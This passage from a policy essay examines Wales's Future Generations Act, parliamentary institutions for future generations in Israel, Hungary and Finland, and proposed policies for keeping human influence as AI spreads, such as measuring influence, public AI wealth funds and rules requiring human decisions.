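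Prevention, the way of working that most resembles policy investment, has been the biggest disappointment. Walker wrote in the 2025 report that public bodies were cutting their prevention budgets and leaving the health service to deal with avoidable illness. He asked the Welsh Government to set aside money for prevention and increase it every year.

The government refused, saying earmarked money makes it harder for councils and other bodies to manage their own budgets. It also argued that prevention should influence every decision, so spending on it is difficult to separate from other spending. The committee rejected this second argument and said the Act's most pressing problem was the failure to make prevention part of decision-making.

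The way public money is divided helps explain the failure. Suppose a council spends £1 million a year on home visits that prevent falls among older people and save the local health board £1.5 million. If the council cancels the visits to balance its budget, it saves £1 million, but the public sector as a whole loses £500,000. The Act requires the council to think about the health board but gives it none of the health board's money. The two could pool funds through their Public Services Board, though the Welsh Government told the committee that attempts to do this had had mixed success.

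Nobody has measured the Act's overall effect. The 2025 report notes that direct carbon emissions in Wales fell by 27 per cent between 2015 and 2021, while life expectancy got worse. Neither trend is strong evidence about the Act without a comparison with similar places that had no such law. Crompton told the committee that judging the Act's value for money would be difficult, if not impossible.

The last Labour government commissioned a design for an evaluation but left the decision to its successor. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee wants the new government to produce draft findings from a rapid review by June 2027 and to change the law before the next Senedd election in 2030.

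### Encouragement or enforcement

Critics told the committee that the Act lacks enforcement power. According to a letter from Walker quoted in the Caerphilly Observer, people have occasionally tried to use the Act in a judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, but the court has never allowed such a case to proceed.

The law may be a little stronger than that record suggests. Caer Smyth, an academic at Cardiff University, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that judges could probably enforce some of its duties, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. But these duties govern how a public body makes a decision, not what it decides, so a court could make a council reconsider its housing software, but the council could still choose to buy it.

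The Act's defenders say that it relies on encouragement by design. Jane Hutt, the minister then responsible for it, told the committee that its purpose was to promote better decisions rather than to give people rights they could enforce against public bodies. Walker argued that the Act encourages innovation and shared responsibility in a way that sanctions would not. Representatives of the health service and the environmental regulator feared that stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with compliance. Their concern is plausible, since a council that might face the commissioner in court would have less reason to ask his office for help with a plan that was going wrong.

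A powerful commissioner may also make enemies. Two academics reminded the committee that Israel had abolished a similar office that could delay legislation.

Encouragement should work best where officials want to plan for the long term but do not know how. The 2025 report found strong support for the Act among public servants, and the number of requests for advice suggests that many of them find the advice useful. But the body that represents the Welsh health service told the committee that the main difficulty was immediate operational and financial pressure. A hospital manager who already understands prevention but has no money for it will not gain much from more advice.

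The commissioner's encouragement also depends on public bodies fearing embarrassment if they reject recommendations. They have little to fear if few voters have heard of the commissioner.

The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee found opinion fairly evenly split and recommended a middle course. It asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner go to court when a public body's decision conflicts with the Act's principles and goals. Howe had suggested a narrower power, limited to bodies that failed to comply with a section 20 review. The committee also suggested that the Senedd take over appointing and funding the commissioner, so that ministers no longer controlled the budget of someone who might criticise them. Hutt said in evidence in December 2025 that she saw no need for stronger enforcement, but she was willing to let a future evaluation consider it.

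### What the Act did about AI

AI is a test of whether the Act can make public bodies look beyond early savings. The commissioner's 2025 report found that public bodies had not included AI in their well-being objectives, and it recommended a commission on AI's impact. The report's headline calls to action covered subjects such as food, culture and the living wage, but not AI. By July 2026, however, the commissioner's office had made AI a "critical focus".

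The Welsh Government, then led by Labour, published its *AI Plan for Wales* in November 2025. It promised that every decision to adopt AI would take account of future generations, but it did not propose a commission on AI's impact. To support the responsible adoption of AI, the plan relies on an Office for AI inside the government, an advisory group of outside experts and a group of senior public officials. Walker's office belongs to the officials' group, so it had a chance to influence the plan.

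The plan covers many of the familiar risks:

- biased algorithms and breaches of privacy
- people without internet access or digital skills being left behind
- unfair treatment at work
- AI's use of energy and other effects on the environment

It also calls for human oversight and says that AI in schools should not replace human connection. It does not mention that people could gradually lose influence over public institutions, the economy or culture.

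The Welsh Government's integrated impact assessment of its *AI plan for Wales* goes through the Act's five ways of working in turn. The passage on prevention, where a slow harm would most naturally be discussed, is mostly about the risk that Wales could miss out on AI's benefits and about planned investment in data centres. Its one example of planning for the risks is collecting data in both Welsh and English. Elsewhere the assessment mentions possible effects on the workforce, human rights, the environment and wider society, but neither its main section nor its conclusion discusses a loss of human influence.

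This comes close to what the Institute of Welsh Affairs calls future-generations washing, but the government's officials may never have come across the argument about gradual disempowerment. Their list of risks resembles those in many other AI policies. In that case they were not discounting the risk, though the Act's duty to think about the long term did not lead them to discover it either. Such a duty can make officials take a known problem more seriously, but it does not specify which unfamiliar problems they should look for.

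Some of the plan's commitments could still help unintentionally. The government promised a register of the AI systems that public bodies use, and officials would need one to work out which services depend on AI. The plan also says public service designers should consider non-digital routes for people who need them. A council that kept a telephone line and a front desk for housing applicants would also keep some staff who knew how to handle applications without software.

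The Welsh Government did not ask public bodies to keep enough trained staff to run an automated service by hand, so the plan is not an example of a government paying early to preserve human influence. Tight budgets may lead public bodies to keep fewer such staff. The plan calls investment in AI "a necessity" because demand for services is rising while resources are limited. According to the impact assessment, some of the money will have to come out of existing budgets if there is no new funding. A council that pays for software by leaving vacancies unfilled will find it harder to manage without the software later.

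### The limits of Welsh power

Wales has limited powers over AI. The Welsh Government notes in the assessment that AI policy is the UK government's responsibility. The UK government also controls employment law and most taxes, so the Senedd could not regulate AI developers or create a general levy on companies that replace their staff with AI.

The Welsh Government's lack of power over AI developers explains why the plan proposes no new laws. But the government runs or funds hospitals, schools and councils and can decide how they use AI, so that lack of power doesn't explain why the plan has nothing on keeping services able to run without AI.

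The government elected in May 2026 could fill this gap. It must set its own well-being objectives, and ministers must publish a Future Trends Report within 12 months of the election, according to Future Generations Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). If the new objectives covered public bodies' dependence on AI, that would be the first sign that the Act had made a Welsh government consider the problem. Ministers could also use the trends report to examine what would happen if that dependence kept growing for twenty years.

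In November 2026 Walker called for a more immediate measure, a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales until the country has national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). A pause would be a larger intervention than anything in the AI plan, and ministers can refuse it. It would not directly affect how Welsh public bodies use AI, because their software can run on computers elsewhere.

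### Which of Jacobs' conditions the Act changes

Of the conditions for long-term investment, the Act most improves expected long-term returns. Its trends reports, audits and advice can give officials better reasons to believe that an investment will bring long-term benefits. The improvement is probably small so far. The last government said it could not easily separate spending on prevention from other spending, and a finance minister who does not know how much the government spends on prevention cannot easily show what that spending achieves.

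The Act does little for electoral safety, and is more useful to ministers in arguments with colleagues than in elections. In principle, a minister who raised a tax to prepare for AI could tell voters that the law required her to think about their grandchildren, but that defence would work only with people who knew about the law and respected it. In a survey that Walker shared with the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee, nearly 80 per cent of his office's stakeholders said they understood the Act at least fairly well, but public awareness is low.

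The Act has hardly changed institutional capacity, because it does not give anyone a veto. The council in the earlier example can still cancel its home visits and leave the health board to pay for treating the falls that result. Ministers can still let trained staff go to save money, leaving a later government to cope when the software fails.

A right to go to court would be a small step towards a veto point. If the council ignored the long-term effects of its housing software, the commissioner could ask a judge to make it reconsider. The council might only write a better assessment and carry on, but a court case would take time and money, so it might prefer to settle by agreeing to keep a few trained assessors.

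## How other institutions for future generations have fared

The Welsh commissioner can advise public bodies and review their work but cannot stop their decisions. Israel and Hungary gave similar officials more power, and neither office survived in its original form beyond its first holder. Finland gave the job to a parliamentary committee with hardly any formal power, which is still at work after 33 years. The details of these cases support only part of the rule that politicians abolish strong bodies and ignore weak ones.

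### Israel's power to delay

In March 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commissioner for Future Generations. Three Knesset members and three academics drew up a shortlist, and the Speaker chose from it. The post went to Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been the legal adviser to the Knesset's law committee. His term was five years and the Speaker could renew it.

A guide by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations sets out how the office worked. The law covered twelve subjects, including education, the economy and technology, so a commissioner could have examined AI. The Knesset's staff sent every bill to Shoham, the commissioner, and he decided which ones mattered for future generations. Committee chairs then had to invite him to their debates and give him reasonable time to collect data and prepare an opinion. A summary of his opinion went to the whole Knesset with the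 bill. He could also demand documents from ministries, councils and state companies, unless a minister objected on grounds such as national security.

None of these powers was a veto, but the right to enough time to prepare an opinion came close to one, because a minister who needed a bill passed quickly might prefer to change a clause rather than wait. According to *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (Krajnyák, 2023), Shoham claimed this right even when the law required the Knesset to decide by a fixed date.

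Shoham said he rarely used the power, and only behind the scenes, because a commissioner who delays a bill "risks drawing antagonism from all sides". The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes this remark and explains why the office closed. Members of the Knesset thought it cost too much and had too much authority to interfere in their work. One complained that Shoham had gone beyond supplying facts and judged what was morally good or bad, "depriving us of our role". His term ended in 2006, and the Knesset abolished the commission the next year.

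Shoham also did less confrontational work, such as sitting on the steering committee for a mandatory pension law. The law followed a crisis in pension funds that had misjudged future trends. Compulsory saving is close to a policy investment, but Shoham was only one member of the committee, so the law is weak evidence of what his office achieved.

### Hungary's ombudsman loses his office

Hungary's parliament voted almost unanimously in November 2007 to create a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, according to the office's own *Annual Report 2009*. In May 2008, parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, to a six-year term.

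Fülöp's strongest powers concerned polluters rather than legislation. He could call on a company to stop damaging the environment illegally and, if it refused, ask a court to make it stop and repair the damage. Krajnyák notes that Fülöp seldom used these powers, partly because they resembled those of the government's environmental authorities. Assessing his own office in the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016), he recalled handling about 200 substantial complaints a year and said that the government had accepted many of his legislative proposals at least in part.

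A new government with a two-thirds majority replaced the constitution in 2011. It merged the separate ombudsmen for civil rights, minorities and future generations into one Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, with a deputy for future generations. Fülöp said there had been an attempt to abolish his office completely, and that hundreds of campaign groups, religious organisations and some political forces had saved the deputy's post. He challenged the merger in the Constitutional Court. The case then passed to the new commissioner, who did not pursue it, and the court rejected it.

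The deputy cannot take polluters to court and must ask the commissioner to start an investigation or a constitutional case. Yet the post has had some influence. In 2017 the Constitutional Court relied on an opinion from the commissioner and the deputy when it ruled against selling protected natural areas without legal guarantees for their conservation. In 2018 Hungary's president used the deputy's arguments to challenge a law that would have allowed unlimited drilling of groundwater wells, and the court found the law unconstitutional.

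The court could rule this way because the 2011 constitution requires the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources for future generations. Fülöp had pressed for the constitution to mention future generations while politicians were drafting it. The constitution ended his independent office, but this duty gave his successors a stronger legal argument than he had had.

### Finland's committee and its work on AI

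Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993. The committee has seventeen members, usually senior figures from the parties, and works mainly as a think tank on the future, science and technology. Once each electoral term, the government sends parliament a two-part report on the future, and the committee prepares parliament's response.

The committee's latest response, *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026), deals with a government report that describes four possible worlds in 2045, one of them dominated by technology giants. The government also described several possible futures for democracy, including one in which large companies control it. This scenario resembles part of gradual disempowerment, although in it people lose influence to companies. The government presented it as a possibility, not a forecast.

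Experts praised the report's quality but told the committee that it gave no probabilities, which made it hard to set priorities. They also found little in it about who should do what in each scenario. A minister could therefore agree with the report and still not know whether to spend money. In parliament's debate on the report (*Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd*, 2026), the committee backed the experts' call for a more systematic assessment of each scenario's likelihood and impact.

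The evidence that the committee influences how the government plans is stronger than the evidence that it influences what the government decides. All the ministries prepared the government's report together because parliament had asked for this in its previous response. But when parliament invited sixteen other committees to comment on the report, only seven did. The finance committee, which deals with the budget, did not comment.

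The committee took up AI unusually early. In April 2021 it questioned GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, about poverty, unemployment and education, as the Finnish Parliament reported in *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee* (2021). The committee's staff had given the model two personalities, Muskie and Saara. The committee wanted to see whether AI could supply views and arguments as human experts do, and it planned to commission a report written entirely by AI. It was therefore testing, on a small scale, the replacement of human advisers with AI, which worries people who write about gradual disempowerment.

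More conventional studies followed. In 2022 the committee published *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa*, a book by twenty AI researchers and other experts. *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues, 2025) used a method the committee had commissioned in 2012 for tracking a hundred emerging technologies and their effects on society.

In February 2026 the committee held a hearing on AI's threats and opportunities. The minutes, *Pöytäkirja TuVP 6/2026 vp* (2026), list written evidence from a preparedness specialist at the National Emergency Supply Agency, which plans for disruptions to essential supplies. Such an agency would be well placed to check whether services could run without AI.

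### Whether power is fatal

| Body | Who chooses | Strongest power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner | Speaker, from a shortlist | Taking time over an opinion, which could delay a bill | Abolished after one term |
| Hungary's original ombudsman | Parliament | Asking a court to stop a polluter | Merged after less than four years |
| Hungary's deputy commissioner | Parliament, by a two-thirds majority | Proposing constitutional cases | In place since 2012 |
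| Finland's committee | Parliament, from its own members | Publishing reports and recommendations | In place since 1993 |

John and MacAskill infer from Israel and Hungary that bodies with a veto or similarly decisive powers are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle. The Israeli case supports this fairly well, because Knesset members objected to the commissioner's authority. The Hungarian case is weaker evidence, because Fülöp had no veto over legislation, he seldom used his strongest powers, and the government merged other ombudsmen's offices along with his.

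Three countries are also a very small sample. If every such body had an even chance of being abolished or downgraded, regardless of its power, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that the two stronger bodies would fall and the weaker one survive. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because people who write about these institutions may have chosen Israel and Hungary for being striking failures.

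The US Office of Technology Assessment shows that an institution with no power over legislation can be useful and still be abolished. It advised Congress from 1972 until Congress abolished it in 1995, and produced 750 studies. In a 1990 survey, 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis that John and MacAskill cite found that its work on synthetic fuels helped to save about $60 billion. By contrast, New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, which has powers to investigate, has existed since 1986 and had a major role in the country's 2019 climate law, according to Krajnyák.

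How an institution fares may depend less on its power than on whose authority it intrudes on. Shoham was an outsider who could upset the Knesset's timetable, while the Finnish committee consists of politicians who would lose their own seats on it if they abolished it. The Hungarian deputy gets much of his influence from a court that would exist without him. He supplies an argument, but the judges decide whether to overturn the law, so a government that resents the result has to quarrel with the court.

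Living supporters also matter, because future people cannot protest when a parliament closes the office that represents them. The Hungarian deputy's post survived because campaigners and churches spoke up, many of whom had presumably dealt with the office through its work on local complaints. A body concerned with AI might win similar allies by investigating complaints about automated decisions on benefits or jobs, as well as writing about long-term risks.

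Legal protection may also help such institutions survive, but only to a limited extent. The Knesset could end its commission by ordinary legislation. A constitutional clause is harder to remove, but Hungary's new government had enough seats to replace the whole constitution.

### Speaking for the future in a small group

Researchers in Japan have tried to represent future people without creating an office. In Future Design, an approach developed by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues, some participants in a discussion speak as if they belonged to a later generation.

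*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya, Mifune and Saijo, 2017) tested whether groups choose differently when one member represents future generations. Groups of three chose between an option that paid them more and a sustainable one that left more money for later groups. When all three members spoke for themselves, 28 per cent of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 60 per cent when one member had to speak for later groups.

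The spokesperson may not have changed anyone's mind. Suppose each member of a three-person group had a 35 per cent chance of preferring the sustainable option, and the majority decided. The group would then choose it about 28 per cent of the time. If one member always supported it, only one of the other two would have to agree, which would happen about 58 per cent of the time (1 − 0.65²). A reserved vote could therefore produce almost the same result as the experiment without any persuasion, and no parliament reserves a third of its votes for future people. The groups in the experiment did talk before choosing, though, so persuasion may have played a part.

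The town of Yahaba in northern Japan used Future Design for real planning in 2015. Some groups of residents made proposals as themselves, and others imagined that they were living in 2060. The groups then negotiated a joint list, and more than half of the measures came from the 2060 groups. The town later used Future Design to prepare its long-term plan, so the method had some effect beyond the original exercise. But nobody has shown that participants later vote for higher taxes or influence neighbours who did not take part.

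Ireland's Citizens' Assembly offers better evidence that a small group's discussions can affect national policy, though its members did not represent future generations. From 2016, its 100 members considered subjects including abortion, climate change and the ageing population. John and MacAskill report that the assembly's work led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and that it substantially shaped the government's climate plan. The abortion decision took effect through a vote open to millions of people who had not been in the assembly. A levy whose benefits would arrive in twenty years would need similar support from people who had not spent weekends listening to experts.

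### John and MacAskill's proposals

As longtermists, John and MacAskill think improving the distant future is of great moral importance because most people who will ever live have not been born. They attribute short-termism to ignorance of the future, lack of motivation to care about it, and institutions that penalise people who do. They propose four main reforms.

The most modest proposal is a set of government research institutes free to choose their subjects. Professional associations, rather than politicians, might select the researchers, and the law might require the legislature to read and answer their reports. The US Office of Technology Assessment had shown that such advice could be useful, but the office could not prevent its own closure.

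The second reform is a permanent futures assembly of 50 to 250 randomly selected citizens. They would receive pay comparable to a legislator's, serve for about two years and advise on behalf of future generations. They would not need to raise campaign money or seek re-election. John and MacAskill expect that a government would risk its reputation by ignoring the assembly, which is plausible only if voters take notice of what the assembly recommends.

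They also propose posterity impact statements for any bill with significant effects beyond two to four years. A British bill from 2020 would have required public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead. The only penalty for a harmful proposal might be embarrassment, or its sponsors might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. A statement would be easier to produce for a bridge than for a bill that automated benefit decisions, because officials would need to estimate how far the bill weakened people's influence, and there is no agreed way to do that.

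The last reform is an upper house devoted to future generations. Every law would need its consent, and most of its members would be chosen at random. Members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later, perhaps as judged by the members sitting at that time. Each group of members would then have a reason to judge its predecessors fairly, because a later group would judge it.

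In Jacobs' terms, this house would be a veto point for people who cannot organise. It could block a law that shifted a burden onto them, which none of the other reforms could do. But both houses would have to agree to any investment, and they might block each other. John and MacAskill call the idea speculative and think it would need a more long-term culture than any modern nation has. They recommend starting with the modest reforms, partly because the next government is less likely to repeal them.

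### Who may speak for the unborn

Future people cannot choose a representative, give instructions or dismiss someone who misrepresents them. The Knesset member who accused Shoham of making moral judgements raised a version of this objection. Krajnyák adds that lawyers disagree about who belongs to future generations and whether people who do not exist can have rights.

The problem would be acute for AI. One commissioner could argue that future people would want faster automation because it would make them richer and healthier, while another could argue that they would want to keep control of their institutions. Both might be sincere, and the people they claimed to represent could not vote to settle the disagreement.

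One reply is that societies already appoint guardians for people who cannot choose their own, such as young children. This works well for basic needs, since almost any future person will need food, clean water and a functioning state. It works less well for trade-offs between wealth and influence, because living people disagree about them.

Fülöp gave a more practical answer. He thought local communities knew their own environmental problems best and could filter out selfish short-term interests through open discussion. He counted the young and the unborn as part of the community. He also believed people are more responsible for the near future, because later generations will share responsibility for what comes after. His approach avoids guessing what people in 2300 will want, but local communities may be as short-sighted as parliaments.

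The futures assembly relies on a similar idea. Its members can claim to speak for today's public because random selection makes them typical of it, though it does not make them typical of people in 2100.

The objection is strongest against a body that can overrule elected politicians. An adviser needs much less authority, since a parliament can reject its advice. Elected politicians can also authorise an office themselves, as they did in Israel and Hungary, but an office justified this way cannot claim to be permanent, because politicians can later withdraw their permission.

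### The UN declaration and the EU strategy

International bodies have so far avoided the objection by giving nobody much power. A 2013 report by the UN Secretary-General suggested a High Commissioner or special envoy for future generations, and Krajnyák found that ten years later the UN had carried out none of the report's proposals. In September 2024 UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which commits them politically but not legally. Governments are due to report in 2028 on their progress.

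The European Commission adopted its first *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* in March 2026. It lists 15 actions, such as training officials to think about the future, checking how major initiatives would affect young people, and compiling an index of fairness between generations. The Commission will publish a progress report in early 2028 to contribute to the UN's review.

The Commission will ask its ethics advisers for analysis and recommendations on AI, and it supports an AI tool that would help officials analyse long-term policy. The strategy mentions that changes in work could worsen inequality, but it mostly treats AI as a source of opportunity for people who learn the right skills. It does not discuss whether citizens could lose influence over institutions.

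The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, called the EU's approach "rather symbolic and aspirational" because it relies on dialogue and shared good practice instead of enforceable measures. The criticism is fair, but the Commission's index could become useful if it measured whether each generation can still influence decisions, as well as its income and housing. This would provide some of the evidence that governments lack about gradual disempowerment. The Commission has not announced a plan to do this.

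### Harm to people already alive

Most of these institutions exist to represent people who have not been born, but gradual disempowerment could also harm people who are already working and voting. An office worker who is 25 in 2026 will be 49 in 2050, and serious effects could arrive by then even on the slower of Patel and Erdil's forecasts. If the loss of influence became permanent, later generations would suffer too.

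This weakens the objection about authority. Today's office workers can elect a representative, complain to an ombudsman and say what they would be willing to give up. But they lack a clear view of their own future, so they may need better information and credible promises more than they need a spokesperson.

A narrow mandate could also leave a gap. A commissioner who saw the job as protecting the unborn might leave automation to the employment ministry, while the ministry concentrated on this year's redundancies. The Israeli law avoided this gap by defining the commissioner's work by subject, including technology and the economy, and the EU strategy avoids it by covering every age group, living or unborn.

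Future Design would need only a small change to address slow-onset AI risk. Yahaba's residents spoke for people living in 2060, and some of the younger ones could expect to be alive then. A council planning to automate its housing service could ask its younger tenants and staff to speak as their 2050 selves about which decisions they would still want a person to make.

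## Which investments could be adopted now and made to last

Offices for future generations mostly recommend policies, so they need good ones to recommend. Kulveit and colleagues suggest three that a government could start now: measuring human influence regularly, requiring by law that people take part in certain decisions, and strengthening public institutions. Politicians have proposed a fourth, a public stake in AI wealth. Few of these proposals specify who would pay and who would gain, so much of that must be inferred.

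### Measuring human influence

Many governments already publish labour's share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues would add AI's share, counted separately from labour and capital. They would also track what proportion of major company decisions AI systems mostly make, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. Statisticians could estimate how much popular content people still create and how much courts and security forces rely on AI. They could also measure how complex legislation is, since people have trouble controlling laws they cannot understand.

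All of these measures have flaws. Legislation was growing more complex before AI, and a company could credit a manager with a decision she only approved. But officials in 2035 will not be able to collect figures for 2027, so even an imperfect series is more useful the earlier it starts.

Taxpayers would pay for the surveys, and firms would spend time filling them in. Later governments would gain evidence of a slow change they might otherwise miss. Early on, the surveys would provide the better information about jobs that many voters already want. A ministry might also learn which software it cannot do without before that software fails.

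### A public stake in AI wealth

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the largest public stake. His bill would give the federal government half of each AI company with annual sales above $200 million, through a one-time tax payable in shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and proposes a 5 per cent annual dividend. That would be $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 for each American.

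Existing shareholders would pay immediately, including people whose pension funds own the companies. The public would gain now, through the dividend, and later. By Jacobs' definition, however, the transfer is redistribution, and the policy becomes an investment only if the fund saves some of its returns. If the shares earned 5 per cent a year above inflation, a fund that paid out all of it would be no larger in real terms after twenty years, while one that paid out 3 per cent a year would be almost 50 per cent larger.

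The bill had no listed cosponsors when Columbia Gorge News reported on it. President Trump said that month that his administration would "look into" a government stake in AI companies, but a sovereign wealth fund he had asked officials to plan in February 2025 still did not exist. In Britain, *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) called for a National AI Dividend Fund. Canada is creating a general wealth fund with $25 billion in borrowed money over three years, according to CPA Ontario. Borrowing spares today's taxpayers, but later taxpayers will lose money if the fund earns less than the interest on the debt.

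Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a government stake in AI companies would give officials a reason to make sure the companies never fail. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public stake as insurance against regulation. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of public ownership overlook its civic benefits.

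Kulveit and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that the state would gain economic leverage over people who lived on the AI wealth it distributed. Sanders' bill tries to protect the public's influence through an independent commission that would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that harm Americans. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Citizens would therefore influence the companies only through politicians, and would lose that influence if elections stopped mattering.

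### Human decisions and stronger institutions

A law could require that humans make certain public decisions, such as refusing someone benefits or sending them to prison. Taxpayers would pay for the staff, and some applicants would wait longer. Future citizens would have officials who still understood the system and could resist an unlawful order. Voters would also benefit early, because anyone refused housing could ask a named official why.

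Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it. A benefits office does not have to keep up with foreign competitors, but a ministry with a tight budget might still want to evade the rule.

Their ideas for stronger institutions include faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and AI "delegates" that would argue for people's interests in negotiations too fast for humans to follow. A more familiar measure would give auditors and parliamentary committees more staff and AI tools for checking ministries. Taxpayers would pay for the staff and tools, and ministers would face closer scrutiny. Later citizens would gain institutions that could still control a government. Auditors might also win early support by finding wasted money.

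More democracy would not automatically help. Kulveit and colleagues warn that direct democracy could make the state more vulnerable if AI had already pushed culture in a harmful direction.

| Investment | Electoral safety | Expected long-term returns | Institutional capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring influence | Needs little, because the cost is small | Uncertain, but a modest chance of success could justify the cost | Needs little, because there is hardly any burden to shift |
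| Public stake | Dividends could win votes | Good for income, doubtful for influence | Needs a lot, because shareholders will resist |
| Human decisions | Needs some, because services cost more | Good if officials really check cases | Courts could enforce the rule, but ministries could make applicants wait |
| Stronger institutions | Needs little, but earns few votes | Potentially high, hard to demonstrate | Could increase it, but ministers may refuse to give up power |

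Measurement is the easiest to adopt, followed by a narrow rule about human decisions. A public stake could be more popular than either, but its opponents would be much richer. Stronger institutions might do the most to protect the other three policies, but a governing party has little reason to create them while it expects to stay in office.

### Surviving a change of government

Jacobs' theory explains why governments adopt investments, and Jacobs notes that their survival needs a separate explanation. Levin and colleagues offer part of one. They suggest asking three diagnostic questions about any policy meant to last:

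1. What would make it hard to reverse immediately?
2. What would entrench support for it over time?
3. What would expand the population that supports it?

A good answer to the first question gains time, but Levin and colleagues consider only the other two essential. Their best example came about by accident. In the 1930s American policymakers exempted prepaid hospital plans from tax. The plans covered few people at first, but employers, hospitals and doctors learned to work with them, and employees without coverage began to ask for it. Membership of the Blue Cross plans grew from 600,000 in 1937 to more than 15 million in 1945, and each new group of members made it harder to replace private insurance with a public system. They want policymakers to start such processes deliberately.

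British Columbia's carbon tax, one of their more hopeful examples, did not last. The province introduced it in 2008, used the revenue to cut other taxes, and shared some of it with municipalities and school boards, which would lose money if the tax ended. But in 2025 Canada's federal government cancelled its own consumer fuel charge and stopped requiring provinces to have a consumer carbon price, and British Columbia dropped its tax too. The changes cut petrol prices by up to 18 cents a litre in most of the country, according to the Government of Canada's *Legislation to make life more affordable receives Royal Assent* (2026). A policy's supporters need to notice what they would lose if it ended, but a slightly lower income tax was easy to overlook, while drivers could see the cost of the carbon tax whenever they filled up.

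### From one benefits office to a wider rule

Suppose a benefits agency in the hypothetical country handles 500,000 applications a year and refuses a tenth of them. Parliament wants a trained official to decide every refusal but would let software approve the rest. At half an hour each, the refusals would take 25,000 hours a year, or about 15 full-time staff, compared with about 150 if officials checked every application.

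Parliament could make the rule hard to reverse from the start by declaring a refusal invalid unless an official had signed it and given reasons. The agency would then have to pay any claim it refused by software alone, so applicants and their lawyers would start enforcing the rule on the first day. A new majority could still repeal the rule, and Levin and colleagues point out that repeal is easier in a Westminster-style parliament than under the American separation of powers.

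Support would grow if applicants saw officials correct mistakes. Levin and colleagues suggest that schools for solar installers could create a group of workers with a stake in green policy, and a college course for benefits officials might do something similar. Tribunals and offices would also organise their work around the rule, which would make the rule harder to abandon.

Ministers would also be more tempted to abandon the rule as software improved, because 15 salaries would be harder to justify. Busy officials might sign whatever the software recommended. The agency could guard against this by planting some wrong recommendations and publishing how many the officials caught. If they caught hardly any, the rule would protect nobody and would deserve little support.

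Parliament could then extend the rule to housing and tax penalties. If the agencies shared a training college, each new member would lower the cost for the others, which would give the benefits agency a reason to welcome new members. The rule might later cover private insurers. An insurer that already had to employ people would want its rivals to do the same, and could campaign alongside consumer groups. Levin and colleagues call this a "Bootlegger–Baptist" coalition, in which businesses and campaigners support the same regulation for different reasons.

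Expansion could also destroy the rule's original support. If the government staffed the housing service by taking officials from the benefits agency, housing applicants would gain at the expense of benefits applicants. Expansion could also be slow. If the rule took two years to reach each new service, going from one service to ten would take 18 years. Parliament could shorten this by putting a timetable in the first law, so that each service joined automatically unless legislators voted to stop it.

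### Canada's pension bargain

Canada's pension reform of the late 1990s is a good model of an investment that lasted. Actuaries had projected that contributions to the Canada Pension Plan, the state's earnings-related scheme, would have to rise from 5.6 to 14.2 per cent of covered pay by 2030. Under the reform that Parliament passed in December 1997, described in *Bill C-2* (Wrobel and Domingue, 1997), the contribution rate would instead rise from 5.85 to 9.9 per cent by 2003 and then stay there. For a self-employed person at the top of the pay range, annual contributions would rise from about $1,890 to $3,270.

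Most of the extra money would build up a fund, which would grow from two years' worth of benefits to between four and five by 2007. The reform also trimmed future benefits but left existing pensioners alone. Some critics called it a bad deal for the young, who would pay more and earn less than they could from private savings. In the House of Commons, a speaker on the government's side said, "Yes, 9.9 percent is a real cost and no one denies it" (openparliament.ca, 1997).

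Jacobs attributes the government's electoral safety to a divided opposition. Ontario and Quebec each had an effective veto and wanted to shift the burden in opposite directions. Ontario's conservative government called for benefit cuts and a 10 per cent limit on contributions, while Quebec's government, which had links to organised labour, rejected most cuts and preferred to raise contributions over time. As in Washington in 1977, neither side could impose its plan, so both accepted an early increase. Eight of the ten provinces supported the draft law, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Draft Legislation to Amend the Canada Pension Plan Tabled* (1997).

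Two arrangements then protected the money. First, Parliament gave new contributions to an investment board outside the government, whereas the old fund had lent to provinces at favourable interest rates. None of the board's twelve directors could be a politician or government employee. The board had to invest for the benefit of contributors and pensioners, publish accounts and hold public meetings in each participating province. The federal government still appointed the directors, so the board was not completely independent. Second, a rule that predated the reform required the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population, to change the plan's main terms.

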